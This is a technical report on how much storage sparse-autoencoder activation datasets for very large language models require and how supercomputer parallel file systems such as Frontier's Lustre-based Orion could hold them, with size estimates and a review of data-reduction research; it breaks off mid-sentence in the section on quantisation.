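# Storing petabyte-scale model activation datasets on supercomputer parallel file systems

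## What activation datasets are and where a supercomputer would keep them

An activation dataset is a record of the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, use these datasets to train a second, much simpler network that breaks the numbers down into parts a person can try to interpret. The files may fit on a few disks for a small model, but for models with hundreds of billions of parameters they can reach petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which is more storage than most university groups could buy. National supercomputing centres have that much storage, but whether a project could keep such a dataset there also depends on quotas, deletion rules and transfer speeds.

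### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, replaces each token's number with a vector (an ordered list of values) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The number of values in it is the hidden size, d, which is the same at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open models, has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the family, has 126 layers and a hidden size of 16,384.

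Inside a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. A researcher can copy out the output of attention, the output of the MLP, or the residual stream after both. A layer together with one of these positions is a site, and the vector for one token at one site is an activation. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covered three positions in every layer of two Google models with 26 and 42 layers, for a total of 204 sites.

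Each activation is specific to one occurrence of a token. The word "bank" produces different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans, because attention mixes in information from the context. A dataset therefore has to store a vector for every position in the text, rather than one for each vocabulary entry.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) puts a token of text for Llama 3.1 8B at 2 bytes and its activation at 8 kilobytes, 4,096 times as much. (Two bytes is slightly too low, because they can represent only 65,536 distinct tokens and Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000.) The 405B model has a larger hidden size, so its activation vector takes 32 kilobytes, again with 2 bytes per value. A billion tokens take 2 GB as text, but their activations take 8 TB at one site of the 8B model and 33 TB at one site of the 405B model.

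### What a sparse autoencoder does with them

A single value in an activation rarely means much by itself. The working hypothesis in the field is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, that there are many more concepts than the d values could hold separately, and that only a few of them apply to any given token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a shallow network for finding those directions. Its encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix and sets most of the results to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining number by a learned direction and adds up the products, which gives an approximation x̂ of the original:

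f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here σ is the function that does the zeroing, and f(x) has M entries, with M much larger than the length of x. The directions are the columns of W_dec. Together they form the dictionary, whose width is M. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions latents, and trained dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million latents. They minimised the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the number of latents in use, while He and colleagues instead kept only the K largest entries for each token. After training, a researcher collects the passages in which a latent is most active and tries to identify what they have in common. *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* reports that Anthropic found tens of millions of such features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet.

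SAEs are simple networks, but they need many training examples. Ghosh and Mathai (2026) write in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs are usually trained on hundreds of millions to billions of activations, and that little work has tested whether so many are necessary. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE. The interpretability company Goodfire, in its February 2026 post *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, says that SAEs need tens of millions of tokens for smaller models and billions for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Goodfire reasons that large models encode more concepts and finer distinctions.

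Rare concepts are the difficulty, because a sample of activations can miss them entirely. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) gives the probability of this as (1 − p)^U for a sample of U activations, if the concept occurs with probability p at each token and tokens are independent. For a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens, a sample of 100 million activations has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of a billion has a chance below 0.01%. These figures are probably optimistic, because tokens in the same document are far from independent, and one occurrence is hardly enough to learn a direction from.

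The activations also need shuffling because neighbouring tokens are alike. He et al. cut their documents to 1,024 tokens. At that length, a batch of 4,096 activations, the size used in Gemma Scope, would come from about four documents if the activations were kept in reading order, and each training step would pull the SAE towards the topics of those four. Anthropic gives a similar reason, that an SAE can otherwise learn spurious patterns from the order of the data, and compares the growth of the task to going from shuffling a deck of cards to shuffling warehouses full of them. It is less clear how thorough the shuffle must be. Lieberum et al. shuffled activations only within buckets of about a million and guessed, without checking systematically, that a perfect shuffle would add little. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) kept that method for the next generation of models.

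Research groups supply the activations in two ways. Some build an activation cache by running the language model over the text once and writing the activations to disk, then train SAEs from the files. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes this way, and Goodfire stored activations for 3 billion tokens from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, which took up about 33 TB after compression. Others use on-the-fly generation, in which the language model runs during SAE training and the activations are not kept. In the version that He and colleagues describe, the model fills a buffer and the SAE trains on activations from it in random order. When half of them have been used, the model refills the buffer and the program reshuffles it.

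### Storage inside a supercomputer

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) runs Frontier, a supercomputer with 9,856 compute nodes, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Frontier was the world's third-fastest supercomputer in June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Its main file system, Orion, has 679 PB of usable space, according to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*.

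The storage closest to the processors is inside the compute nodes, the individual computers that make up the machine. Each Frontier node has two flash drives of 1.92 TB, and OLCF lists peak rates of 5.5 GB/s for reading and 2 GB/s for writing. Programs on different nodes cannot share files through these drives, and users must copy their data onto them before a job and off again afterwards. OLCF (2023) describes the traditional routine for machine learning as splitting the dataset into pieces, copying the pieces to the nodes and training on each node with the data stored there. The drives suit a working copy of a cache, but the master copy has to be kept elsewhere.

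Scratch is fast shared storage, reachable from every node, for data that current jobs are using. Frontier's scratch is Orion, which OLCF does not back up. Orion is a parallel file system, whose software spreads files over many servers so that thousands of nodes can read and write at the same time. Users still see one ordinary directory tree.

Orion runs Lustre, an open-source file system that stores a file's metadata separately from its contents. Metadata servers hold the file's name, owner, permissions and a record of where its contents are stored. The contents go to object storage targets (OSTs), which are sets of drives managed by storage servers. A node opening a file gets its layout from a metadata server and then exchanges data directly with the storage servers, so the metadata server does not become a bottleneck for large transfers. Orion divides its directory tree among 40 metadata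 targets and assigns each project to one of them (Hanley, 2023, *Orion Lustre and Best Practices*). A project that creates millions of small files therefore puts all of their metadata load on one target.

Lustre can also split one file across several storage targets, which is called striping. For single files above 512 GB, OLCF's *Data Storage and Transfers* recommends splitting them into 16 MB pieces across eight targets. The first piece goes to one target, the second to another, and the ninth goes back to the first target. A striped file can be larger than the free space on any single target, and a program can read it from several targets at once, using their combined bandwidth. Users do not need to set striping for smaller files, because Orion changes the layout as a file grows. It stores the first 256 KB of a file with the metadata, keeps files under 8 MB on a single target, and spreads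 larger files over more.

Striping adds work to ordinary commands. To report the size of a file striped across eight targets, Lustre has to send a request to each server involved. Hanley warns that a single detailed directory listing can trigger thousands of these requests. In a cache of many thousands of files, even checking file sizes puts a load on the system.

Every project on the machine writes to the same scratch space, and few users delete files unprompted. A full file system would stop everyone's jobs. Centres therefore purge scratch, automatically deleting files that nobody has read or changed for a set period (90 days on Orion). OLCF says it does this to maintain the system's performance and availability for all projects. A group that wrote a cache in January and didn't use it again until May could find it deleted, unless the group had asked for an exemption.

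For data that must last longer, a centre offers a nearline archive, which is slower storage on disk and tape. OLCF's archive, Kronos, takes files in on disk, copies them to tape automatically, and does not purge them. Kronos is not connected to Frontier's compute nodes, so users reach it through data transfer nodes, which are separate machines for moving files between storage systems and to other sites. A cache stored in Kronos must be copied back to Orion before anyone can use it to train an SAE.

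### Decimal and binary units

Papers and system specifications in this field give sizes in either decimal or binary units. A terabyte (TB) is 10^12 bytes and a petabyte (PB) is 10^15, while a tebibyte (TiB) is 2^40 bytes and a pebibyte (PiB) is 2^50. The binary unit is 2.4% larger than the decimal one at the kilobyte level, 10% larger at the terabyte level and 12.6% larger at the petabyte level. The 20 PiB that Lieberum and colleagues saved are therefore 22.5 PB, and Orion's 679 PB are 603 PiB.

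Unit labels are not always reliable either. OLCF gives the standard quota on Kronos as 200 TB, but its sample output from the quota command, which counts in blocks of "1T", shows 196. That matches neither 200 decimal terabytes, which are 182 TiB, nor 200 TiB. The difference matters only when a dataset comes close to the limit. Manufacturers usually quote network speeds in bits, so the figures must be divided by eight to get bytes. Each of the four 200-gigabit network cards in a Frontier node can therefore move 25 GB/s.

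## How many bytes the activations of a very large model take up

Four numbers determine the size of an activation dataset:

bytes = tokens × values per site × bytes per value × number of sites

A residual-stream site has d values, where d is the hidden size. A 16-bit value takes 2 bytes and a 32-bit value takes 4. If the sites have different widths, the total number of values across all sites replaces "values per site × number of sites".

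The token count includes only saved positions. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, left out padding and the markers for the beginning and end of a text. The formula omits the labels that link each vector to its place in the text, because sixteen bytes of labels would add only about 0.1% to a 14-kilobyte vector.

### Three datasets that research groups have stored

Gemma Scope is the easiest case to check, because Lieberum and colleagues published most of the numbers. They saved 32-bit values, and the larger of their two main models, Gemma 2 9B, has a hidden size of 3,584. For 8 billion tokens at one site, the formula gives

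8 × 10^9 × 3,584 × 4 bytes = 115 TB,

or 104 TiB. They report "about 100TiB".

In the total for the whole suite, one of the three sites in each layer has a different width. Attention has several heads that work in parallel, and the layer multiplies their combined output by a matrix to bring it back to d values. Lieberum and colleagues read the head outputs before that multiplication. Joined end to end, these outputs have 4,096 values in the 9B model (more than d) and 2,048 in the 2B model (less than its d of 2,304). Across all 204 sites, each token produces about 646,000 values, or 2.6 MB, so eight billion tokens take up 20.7 PB (18.4 PiB).

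Lieberum and colleagues give about 17 PiB for the same set. They may have scaled up the rounded figure of 100 TiB, with d values at every site, which gives 17.2 PiB. Their overall total of about 20 PiB also includes activations for some SAEs trained on 16 billion tokens, three layers of the 27B model, three layers of a chat version of the 9B model, and a reserve of spare tokens. Without the reserve, these extras add about 1.2 PiB, which brings the calculated total to 19.6 PiB. The formula is therefore accurate to within a few percent on the largest dataset for which enough details are public.

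For Goodfire's 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking (d = 7,168), the formula gives 43 TB at 16 bits. The compressed files took up about 33 TB, which is 23% less. Goodfire does not give the number format in its post, but 16 bits is the best fit. At 8 bits, the raw data would take up only 21.5 TB, less than the compressed files. At 32 bits, it would take up 86 TB, so compression would have had to shrink it by more than 60%.

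Gemma Scope 2 is much larger. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 PB in total, nearly five times as much as the first release, although the largest of their models has only 27 billion parameters. Several choices multiplied the volume:

- They covered every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. That is 188 layers, against 68 in the main part of the first release.
- In each layer they again read three sites.
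- They also trained transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that take the input of an MLP and learn to predict its output. These need a fourth vector per layer, the MLP's input. (A group could avoid storing it by subtracting the MLP's output from the residual stream after it, since the sum of the two is what the layer passes on.)
- Every SAE for a base model has a version for the chat model. The chat model has different weights and therefore different activations, so it needs a dataset of its own.

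If McDougall and colleagues kept the 8 billion tokens and 32-bit values of the first release, the base models' activations would take up 59 PB with three sites per layer, or 80 PB with four vectors per layer. The 27B model accounts for half of either figure and the 270M model for about 2%. Chat data and spare tokens would then make up the remaining 30 to 50 PB. Chat datasets as large as the base ones would have brought the total to at least 119 PB, so the chat versions probably used fewer tokens. That would fit with their method, since they made the chat SAEs by fine-tuning the finished base SAEs.

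Training more SAEs on the same site does not require storing more activations. For a given site, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs of several widths and levels of sparsity, some with several random seeds, and all of these can use the same files. Their crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several layers at once, can also use these files if the tokens are in the same order at every layer.

### Estimates for the largest open models

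The table below applies the formula to seven models with public weights, using 8 billion tokens for each. The columns for one layer and for all layers assume one residual-stream vector per layer at 16 bits per value. The last column follows Gemma Scope in using three sites per layer (the combined attention heads, the MLP output and the residual stream) at 32 bits per value.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | d | Combined heads | One layer (TB) | All layers (PB) | Three sites, 32 bits (PB) |
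|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 262 | 33.0 | 198 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 671 billion | 61 | 7,168 | 16,384 | 115 | 7.0 | 60 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 61 | 7,168 | 8,192 | 115 | 7.0 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 60 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 66 | 3.9 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (one stream) | 1.6 trillion | 61 | 7,168 | 16,384 | 115 | 7.0 | 60 |
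| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2.4 trillion | 92 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 131 | 12.1 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 | 7,168 | 12,288 | 115 | 10.7 | 79 |

The figures for V4-Pro come from DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and those for Qwen3.8 come from the dimensions that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published in August 2026. The *Kimi K3* model card on Hugging Face lists 96 attention heads, and SemiAnalysis gives a head size of 128 for most of the model's layers.

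Kimi K3 appears to be the largest open-weight model so far. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) called it the largest in July 2026, and the big releases since then, including Qwen3.8 and Mistral Large 4, have been smaller. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a row because they have the same architecture. Their weights differ, so a group comparing them would need a separate dataset for each.

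The ratio of the last column to the one before it varies by model. For Llama it is exactly six, because the last column counts three sites of equal width at twice the bytes per value. For DeepSeek-V3 it is 8.6, because the model's 128 attention heads of 128 values each are together 2.3 times as wide as d. Reading the attention output after the layer has projected it back to d values would reduce DeepSeek-V3's three-site total from 60 to 42 PB. Lieberum and colleagues read it before that projection, while the heads' contributions are still separate.

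Gemma Scope's recipe would therefore take 198 PB for Llama 3.1 405B alone, almost nine times what Lieberum and colleagues stored for all their models. That total excludes the MLPs' internal values, which a researcher might also want to read. Each Llama layer's MLP has 53,248 of them, more than three times d, but the recipe saves only each MLP's output.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

Saving one vector per layer takes 7.0 PB each for DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), Kimi K2 (1 trillion) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion). It takes 33 PB for Llama 3.1 405B, even though that model has fewer parameters than the other three.

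Even among dense models, in which every token passes through all of the parameters, the size of the dataset does not grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Llama is a dense model, and most of its parameters are in matrices whose two dimensions both grow with the hidden size, d. Each layer has roughly 12d² parameters, so the model has about 12 × 126 × 16,384², or 406 billion. The dataset grows only linearly with d, because it holds 126 × 16,384 values per token, or about 2.1 million. If Meta had doubled the hidden size and kept the number of layers, the model would have four times as many parameters but the dataset would only double.

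The other models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, for which the link is weaker still. In such a model, most layers have many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large MLP, and a routing step sends each token to a few of them. An expert in Kimi K2 has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 values, or 44 million parameters. With 384 experts in each of 60 layers, the experts hold about a trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. Each token uses eight of the 384 experts plus one shared expert, and the layer adds their outputs into a single vector of 7,168 values. Doubling the number of experts would therefore not change the size of the dataset.

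The number of parameters a model uses for each token is not a much better guide to the size of its activations. It is 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3, 32 billion for Kimi K2 and 49 billion for V4-Pro. This number does affect how much computation it takes to produce the activations, so these models need far less computation per token than Llama 405B. Their activations also take up about a fifth as much space.

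The only remaining factors are the model's width (its hidden size) and depth (its number of layers). Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as Kimi K2, but its dataset is only about 50% larger because the two models have the same hidden size and K3 has 93 layers instead of 61. Developers have recently increased capacity mostly by adding experts and layers, and none of the six mixture-of-experts models in the table has more than half of Llama's hidden size. If that continues, activation volumes will grow much more slowly than parameter counts.

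### Models with more than one residual stream

DeepSeek-V4-Pro complicates this picture, because it does not have a single residual stream. It has four parallel ones, each with 7,168 values, and the model learns how to mix them. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the update as

X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

Here X_l is a table of four rows, one for each stream. The four weights in A_l combine the rows into a single vector of 7,168 values, which the layer F_l processes. The four weights in C_l determine how much of the result goes into each stream, and the 4 × 4 matrix B_l mixes the old streams with each other. The model computes all these weights separately for each token. DeepSeek calls the design manifold-constrained hyper-connections. The constraint applies to B_l. Its entries cannot be negative, and each row and each column must add up to 1, so that mixing cannot make the signal grow from layer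 to layer.

Saving all four streams takes 28,672 values per token per layer. For 8 billion tokens at 16 bits per value, that is 459 TB for one layer and 28 PB for all 61 layers. The 28 PB total is 85% of the figure for Llama 405B.

A group could save space in two ways, though each has a drawback. It could store only A_l X_l, the combined vector that the layer reads, which would take the 7.0 PB shown in the table. But the next layer combines the streams with different weights, so the data would be missing anything that this layer ignores. For a dataset of all layers, the group could instead store the attention and MLP outputs, because the equation can be used to compute the streams at any depth from the token's starting vector, the outputs of all earlier layers and the mixing weights. These outputs, 14,336 values per layer, and a few dozen weights would take about 14 PB, half as much as the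 streams. However, to recover the streams at layer 40, a program would have to read the outputs of all the layers before it, and the rounding errors of 16-bit values would add up.

Most of the useful information may be in one stream. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes a crosscoder trained on all the streams of a layer together. Each learned feature was assigned to the stream where its direction was largest, and the features were concentrated in one stream at a time. If V4-Pro behaves the same way, saving only the dominant stream at each layer would bring the volume back to about 7 PB. This would need checking on V4-Pro, since its constraint on mixing could spread features more evenly. A feature with its largest part in one stream may also have smaller parts in the others. There is no settled practice to follow, since most interpretability methods assume a single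 residual stream and do not carry over directly (*Ablate and Rescue*, 2026).

V4-Pro's attention output can also be counted at more than one point. Its 128 heads produce 512 values each, or 65,536 in total. According to the architecture notes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the model compresses these in 16 groups to 16,384 values, then projects the result to 7,168. The table uses 16,384 because Gemma Scope's rule was to read the values just before the final projection. Counting all four streams raises the three-site total from 60 to 102 PB. Using the uncompressed head outputs as well raises it to 198 PB, the same as for Llama 405B.

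Kimi K3 also departs from the standard design by letting layers read the residual streams of earlier layers directly, using an attention score to select among them. An ordinary transformer passes on only the running total. Each layer of Kimi K3 still produces vectors of 7,168 values, so the 10.7 PB estimate holds for one vector per layer. However, a single layer's vector may be a less complete record than in an ordinary transformer, because later layers can use information that is no longer in it. This would be a reason to store more layers of Kimi K3 than of Kimi K2, although nobody seems to have measured how much information a single layer misses.

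### How many tokens groups have used

A model's width and depth are fixed, but researchers choose the number of tokens, and published choices vary by a factor of 80. Qwen-Scope, a 2026 suite of SAEs for Qwen models, used 0.5 billion tokens. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations.

The next table shows the storage each of these budgets would require for the larger models above, at 16 bits per value and one residual-stream vector per layer.

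| Tokens | Where the budget comes from | One layer, d = 7,168 | 61 layers, d = 7,168 | Llama 3.1 405B, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Qwen-Scope | 7.2 TB | 0.44 PB | 2.1 PB |
| 3 billion | Goodfire, Kimi K2 Thinking | 43 TB | 2.6 PB | 12.4 PB |
| 4 billion | Gemma Scope, narrowest SAEs | 57 TB | 3.5 PB | 16.5 PB |
| 8 billion | Gemma Scope, most widths | 115 TB | 7.0 PB | 33 PB |
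| 16 billion | Gemma Scope, widest SAEs | 229 TB | 14 PB | 66 PB |
| 40 billion | OpenAI, GPT-4 | 573 TB | 35 PB | 165 PB |

With Qwen-Scope's budget, a group could save every layer of Kimi K2 in less space than OpenAI's budget would require for one layer.

Part of the spread comes from dictionary width. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, 16 billion for those of about a million, and 8 billion for widths in between. Width therefore grew 64-fold while tokens grew only fourfold, and tokens per latent fell from about 240,000 to 15,000. The OpenAI run had only 2,500 tokens per latent. These were practical choices by groups with different amounts of hardware, so they do not show how many tokens an SAE of a given width needs. Goodfire described its 3 billion tokens as enough for an initial pass over the model.

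A group that plans dictionaries of several widths only has to store activations for the largest token budget, because the narrower SAEs can train on part of the same files. An SAE can also train on more tokens than the cache holds if it makes several passes over the same activations, which is called replay.

### Three reference datasets

This report uses the same three datasets from these tables as examples when judging whether a supercomputer has enough storage. Each dataset covers 8 billion tokens, the number Lieberum and colleagues used for most widths, and stores one uncompressed vector of 16-bit values per token and layer.

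The one-layer dataset is for a model with hidden size d = 7,168, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2. It takes up 115 TB (104 TiB) and is enough to train any number of SAEs on the residual stream at that layer. This is the same size as the dataset for one site of Gemma 2 9B in Gemma Scope, because the hidden size is twice as large and each value takes half as many bytes.

The all-layer dataset covers all 61 layers of the same kind of model and takes up 7.0 PB (6.2 PiB). A group would need it to train an SAE for every layer or to follow a feature through the whole model.

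The dense all-layer dataset covers all 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B, with d = 16,384, and takes up 33 PB (29 PiB). Gemma Scope's 22.5 PB is smaller, but Gemma Scope 2's 110 PB is more than three times as large, so a group with enough storage may well want more than 33 PB.

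## How far the dataset can be shrunk

A group short of space can save fewer layers, fewer tokens or fewer bits per value. The savings multiply because each one reduces a different factor in the size formula. Together they could shrink the all-layer dataset from 7.0 PB to a few tens of terabytes. But the experiments that support saving fewer tokens and bits used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows yet whether the results hold for models with hundreds of billions.

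### Leaving out layers

The simplest way to shrink the dataset is to save only some of the layers, which needs no new method and leaves the saved data intact. Every fourth layer of Kimi K2 (16 of the 61) would take up 1.8 PB. But the group would have to run the model again to study any other layer, and could not follow a feature through the whole model.

The loss is smaller if neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) measured the angle between a token's residual-stream vectors at different layers, grouped the most similar layers, and trained one SAE for each group. For each training example, they took the activation from a randomly chosen layer of the group. This reduced training compute by up to half, with slightly worse reconstruction. It also did better than training a smaller SAE on every layer with the same total compute. On Pythia-1B,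 the grouped SAEs left 18.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 18.8% for the smaller SAEs.

A cache built for this method would need only one vector per token for each group of layers. But Ghilardi and colleagues tested no model larger than Pythia-1B, and they gave the last layer its own SAE because that layer's reconstruction error followed a different pattern.

### Training on the same activations many times

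An SAE that trains on 8 billion examples needs 8 billion stored vectors if every training step uses new activations. Replay reuses activations during training, so a smaller buffer is enough. Koriagin and colleagues measured how small the buffer can be before the SAE gets worse.

The experiments used activations of web text from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B to train SAEs of four widths, from 16,000 to 128,000 latents. Each SAE trained on a total of 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion examples, counting repeats. For each total, the number of distinct activations ranged from the full total (one pass) down to 1/128 of it (128 passes), for 96 runs in all. The score was explained variance, the share of the variation in unseen activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures.

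Very small buffers lowered explained variance. With 16,000 latents and 128 million examples, it was 0.580 for a buffer of 1 million activations and 0.639 when every example was new. But the gains from larger buffers levelled off early. The table shows the smallest buffer that came within 0.005 of the best result.

| Latents | Buffer for 128M examples | Buffer for 640M examples | Buffer for 1.28B examples | Storage saving at 1.28B | Best explained variance at 1.28B |
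|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8M | 20M | 20M | 64× | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 16M | 40M | 40M | 32× | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 16M | 80M | 80M | 16× | 0.703 |
| 128,000 | 16M | 80M | 160M | 8× | 0.720 |

In the longest runs, the necessary buffer doubled each time the dictionary width doubled. Training length mattered much less. For the three narrower dictionaries, the necessary buffer was the same at 640 million and 1.28 billion examples. Longer training therefore mostly adds passes over the buffer, so the storage saving grows.

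The savings range from 8-fold to 64-fold across the whole grid. These figures are somewhat generous because Koriagin and colleagues tested buffer sizes a factor of two apart and counted the smallest one that passed. Using the next size up, which they also list, would halve every saving. The savings also depend on the chosen tolerance of 0.005. At 640 million examples, a tolerance of 0.0025 doubled the buffer for three of the four widths.

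#### A formula for the value of repeats

To predict results between the tested points, Koriagin and colleagues adapted a formula from research on language models that train on repeated text. It converts a buffer of U activations and a total of N training examples into an equivalent number of fresh activations:

N_eff = U [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))], where R = N/U − 1

R is the number of repeat passes, and R\* determines how quickly repeats lose their value. When R is much smaller than R\*, a repeat is worth almost as much as new data and N_eff is close to N. When R is much larger, N_eff levels off at U(1 + R\*). The fit gives

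R\* = 103.3 D^(−0.526)

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 D^(−0.486) − 0.440 N_eff^(−0.477)

where EV is explained variance. The constants reproduce the measured values if D is the number of latents in thousands and N_eff is in millions. R\* is then about 24 for 16,000 latents and 8 for 128,000. A buffer for the widest dictionary can therefore never be worth more than about nine times its size in fresh activations, however often the SAE trains on it.

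The fit's typical error is 0.0048, almost as large as the tolerance that defines a sufficient buffer, so the formula is only a rough guide to buffer size. It gave the same buffer size as the measurements in six of the twelve combinations of width and training length, and a buffer twice as large in the other six.

#### Dictionaries with a million latents

A group studying a very large model would probably want more than 128,000 latents. Gemma Scope included dictionaries of about a million latents for much smaller models, and chanind-goodfire describes training one with 1,048,576 latents on a single GPU in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*

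If the buffer keeps doubling with the width, a million latents would need about 1.28 billion distinct activations. The fitted formula gives about 0.6 billion for a training run of 8 billion examples. Both are extrapolations to eight times the largest width and six times the longest run in the experiment. With the higher number, replay would shrink an 8-billion-token dataset by a factor of six, which is still a large saving but far less than a factor of 64.

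#### Other layers, models and kinds of text

The same flattening appeared in every other setting that Koriagin and colleagues tried, all with 32,000 latents. They tested an early and a late layer of Llama (5 and 25), three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and three ways of making the SAE sparse. A buffer of 40 million activations was enough for 640 million examples of Python code, the same as for web text, but mathematical text needed 80 million. A group that wants a varied dataset should probably plan for a buffer of at least 80 million, since nobody tested a mixture.

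Each result in the grid comes from a single training run, so there are no error bars. The tests also don't show whether larger models need larger buffers at the same dictionary width. Goodfire expects larger models to need more data. That could be consistent with the replay results if larger models mainly need wider dictionaries, but the three Qwen models cover too small a range of sizes to tell.

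### Whether a smaller dataset yields the same features

Two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well but find different features. Researchers usually care about the features, so explained variance alone is weak evidence that most of a dataset can be discarded.

Ghosh and Mathai compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference by 25 million activations, but the features converged much more slowly. Ghosh and Mathai counted a feature as recovered only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the reference SAE, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of recovered features was 2.2% at 5 million activations, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. For an older type, which penalises large feature activations, it rose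 from 28.4% to 47.3%.

This is weaker evidence against small caches than it appears, for two reasons. First, the experiment used each selected activation only once, so it did not test replay, and the low figures may partly reflect too little training. Second, a perfect score is not a realistic target. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on identical data and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

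Yeung (2026) tested replay more directly in *How Small Can We Go?* by training SAEs on GPT-2 for 98 million examples. Some made about five passes over a cache of 20 million tokens, and others used only fresh text. SAEs with different seeds shared 33.3% of their features with replay and 33.4% with fresh text. The shared fraction was 23.0% after a third as much training, and it reached 42.3% after about 16 passes over the cache. Longer training therefore made features more reproducible even without new data. Replay did change some features, since SAEs trained with the same seed on fresh and on repeated text shared about 85% of them.

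#### Which features are unstable

Variation between runs would matter less if the features that change were unimportant. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, punctuation or capital letters. Removing them did little harm to reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Although the individual features changed, together they covered much the same part of the activation space in each run.

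Delisle and Tan (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five models, including GPT-2, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in a second run. They traced this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few positions of the vector, often at the first token of a text. These values can put more than 90% of the variance along one direction. An SAE can build that direction from many combinations of features, and each run finds a different one.

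The two findings are compatible. Most stable features can matter more than most unstable ones even though the top of the ranking is unreliable, because the features that make it unreliable are only about 1% of a dictionary. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features had a match in the affected models. Removing the direction takes no extra storage, because a program can do it while reading the cache.

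Massive activations also make explained variance a risky guide to buffer size. SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction. The replay results do not seem to have this problem, since Koriagin and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length and their scores never exceeded 0.80. A group repeating the test on another model should check for it. Leaving out the first token of each text reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remains at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

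#### Rare concepts and the choice of tokens

None of these tests is very informative about rare concepts. In a buffer of 320 million tokens, a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about three times, compared with 80 times in 8 billion. If tokens are independent, there is a 4% chance that the buffer would contain no examples of it. Replay can only show the SAE the same few examples again. Missing such a concept would barely change the explained variance. Feature counts can also overlook rare concepts. Yeung counted only features active on more than one token in a thousand, about 40% of the dictionary. A group looking for rare behaviour therefore has a good reason to keep more tokens than the replay results suggest.

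For a cache that several projects will use, choosing tokens at random seems a better default than picking activations that are as far apart as possible. Ghosh and Mathai compared the two methods. The second often gave features that were easier to describe automatically, but it made reconstruction worse and favoured unusually long vectors.

### Storing fewer bits per value

The reference datasets use 16 bits per value. Storing a value in 4 bits means rounding it to one of at most 16 levels, so the placement of those levels matters. The simple approach finds the largest absolute value in a vector and spaces the levels evenly up to that size on both sides of zero. This works badly when one value is far larger than the others. If the largest value is 140 and there are seven levels on each side of zero, the levels are 20 apart. Any value between −10 and 10 then rounds to zero, and nearly all the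 values in the vector may fall in that range.

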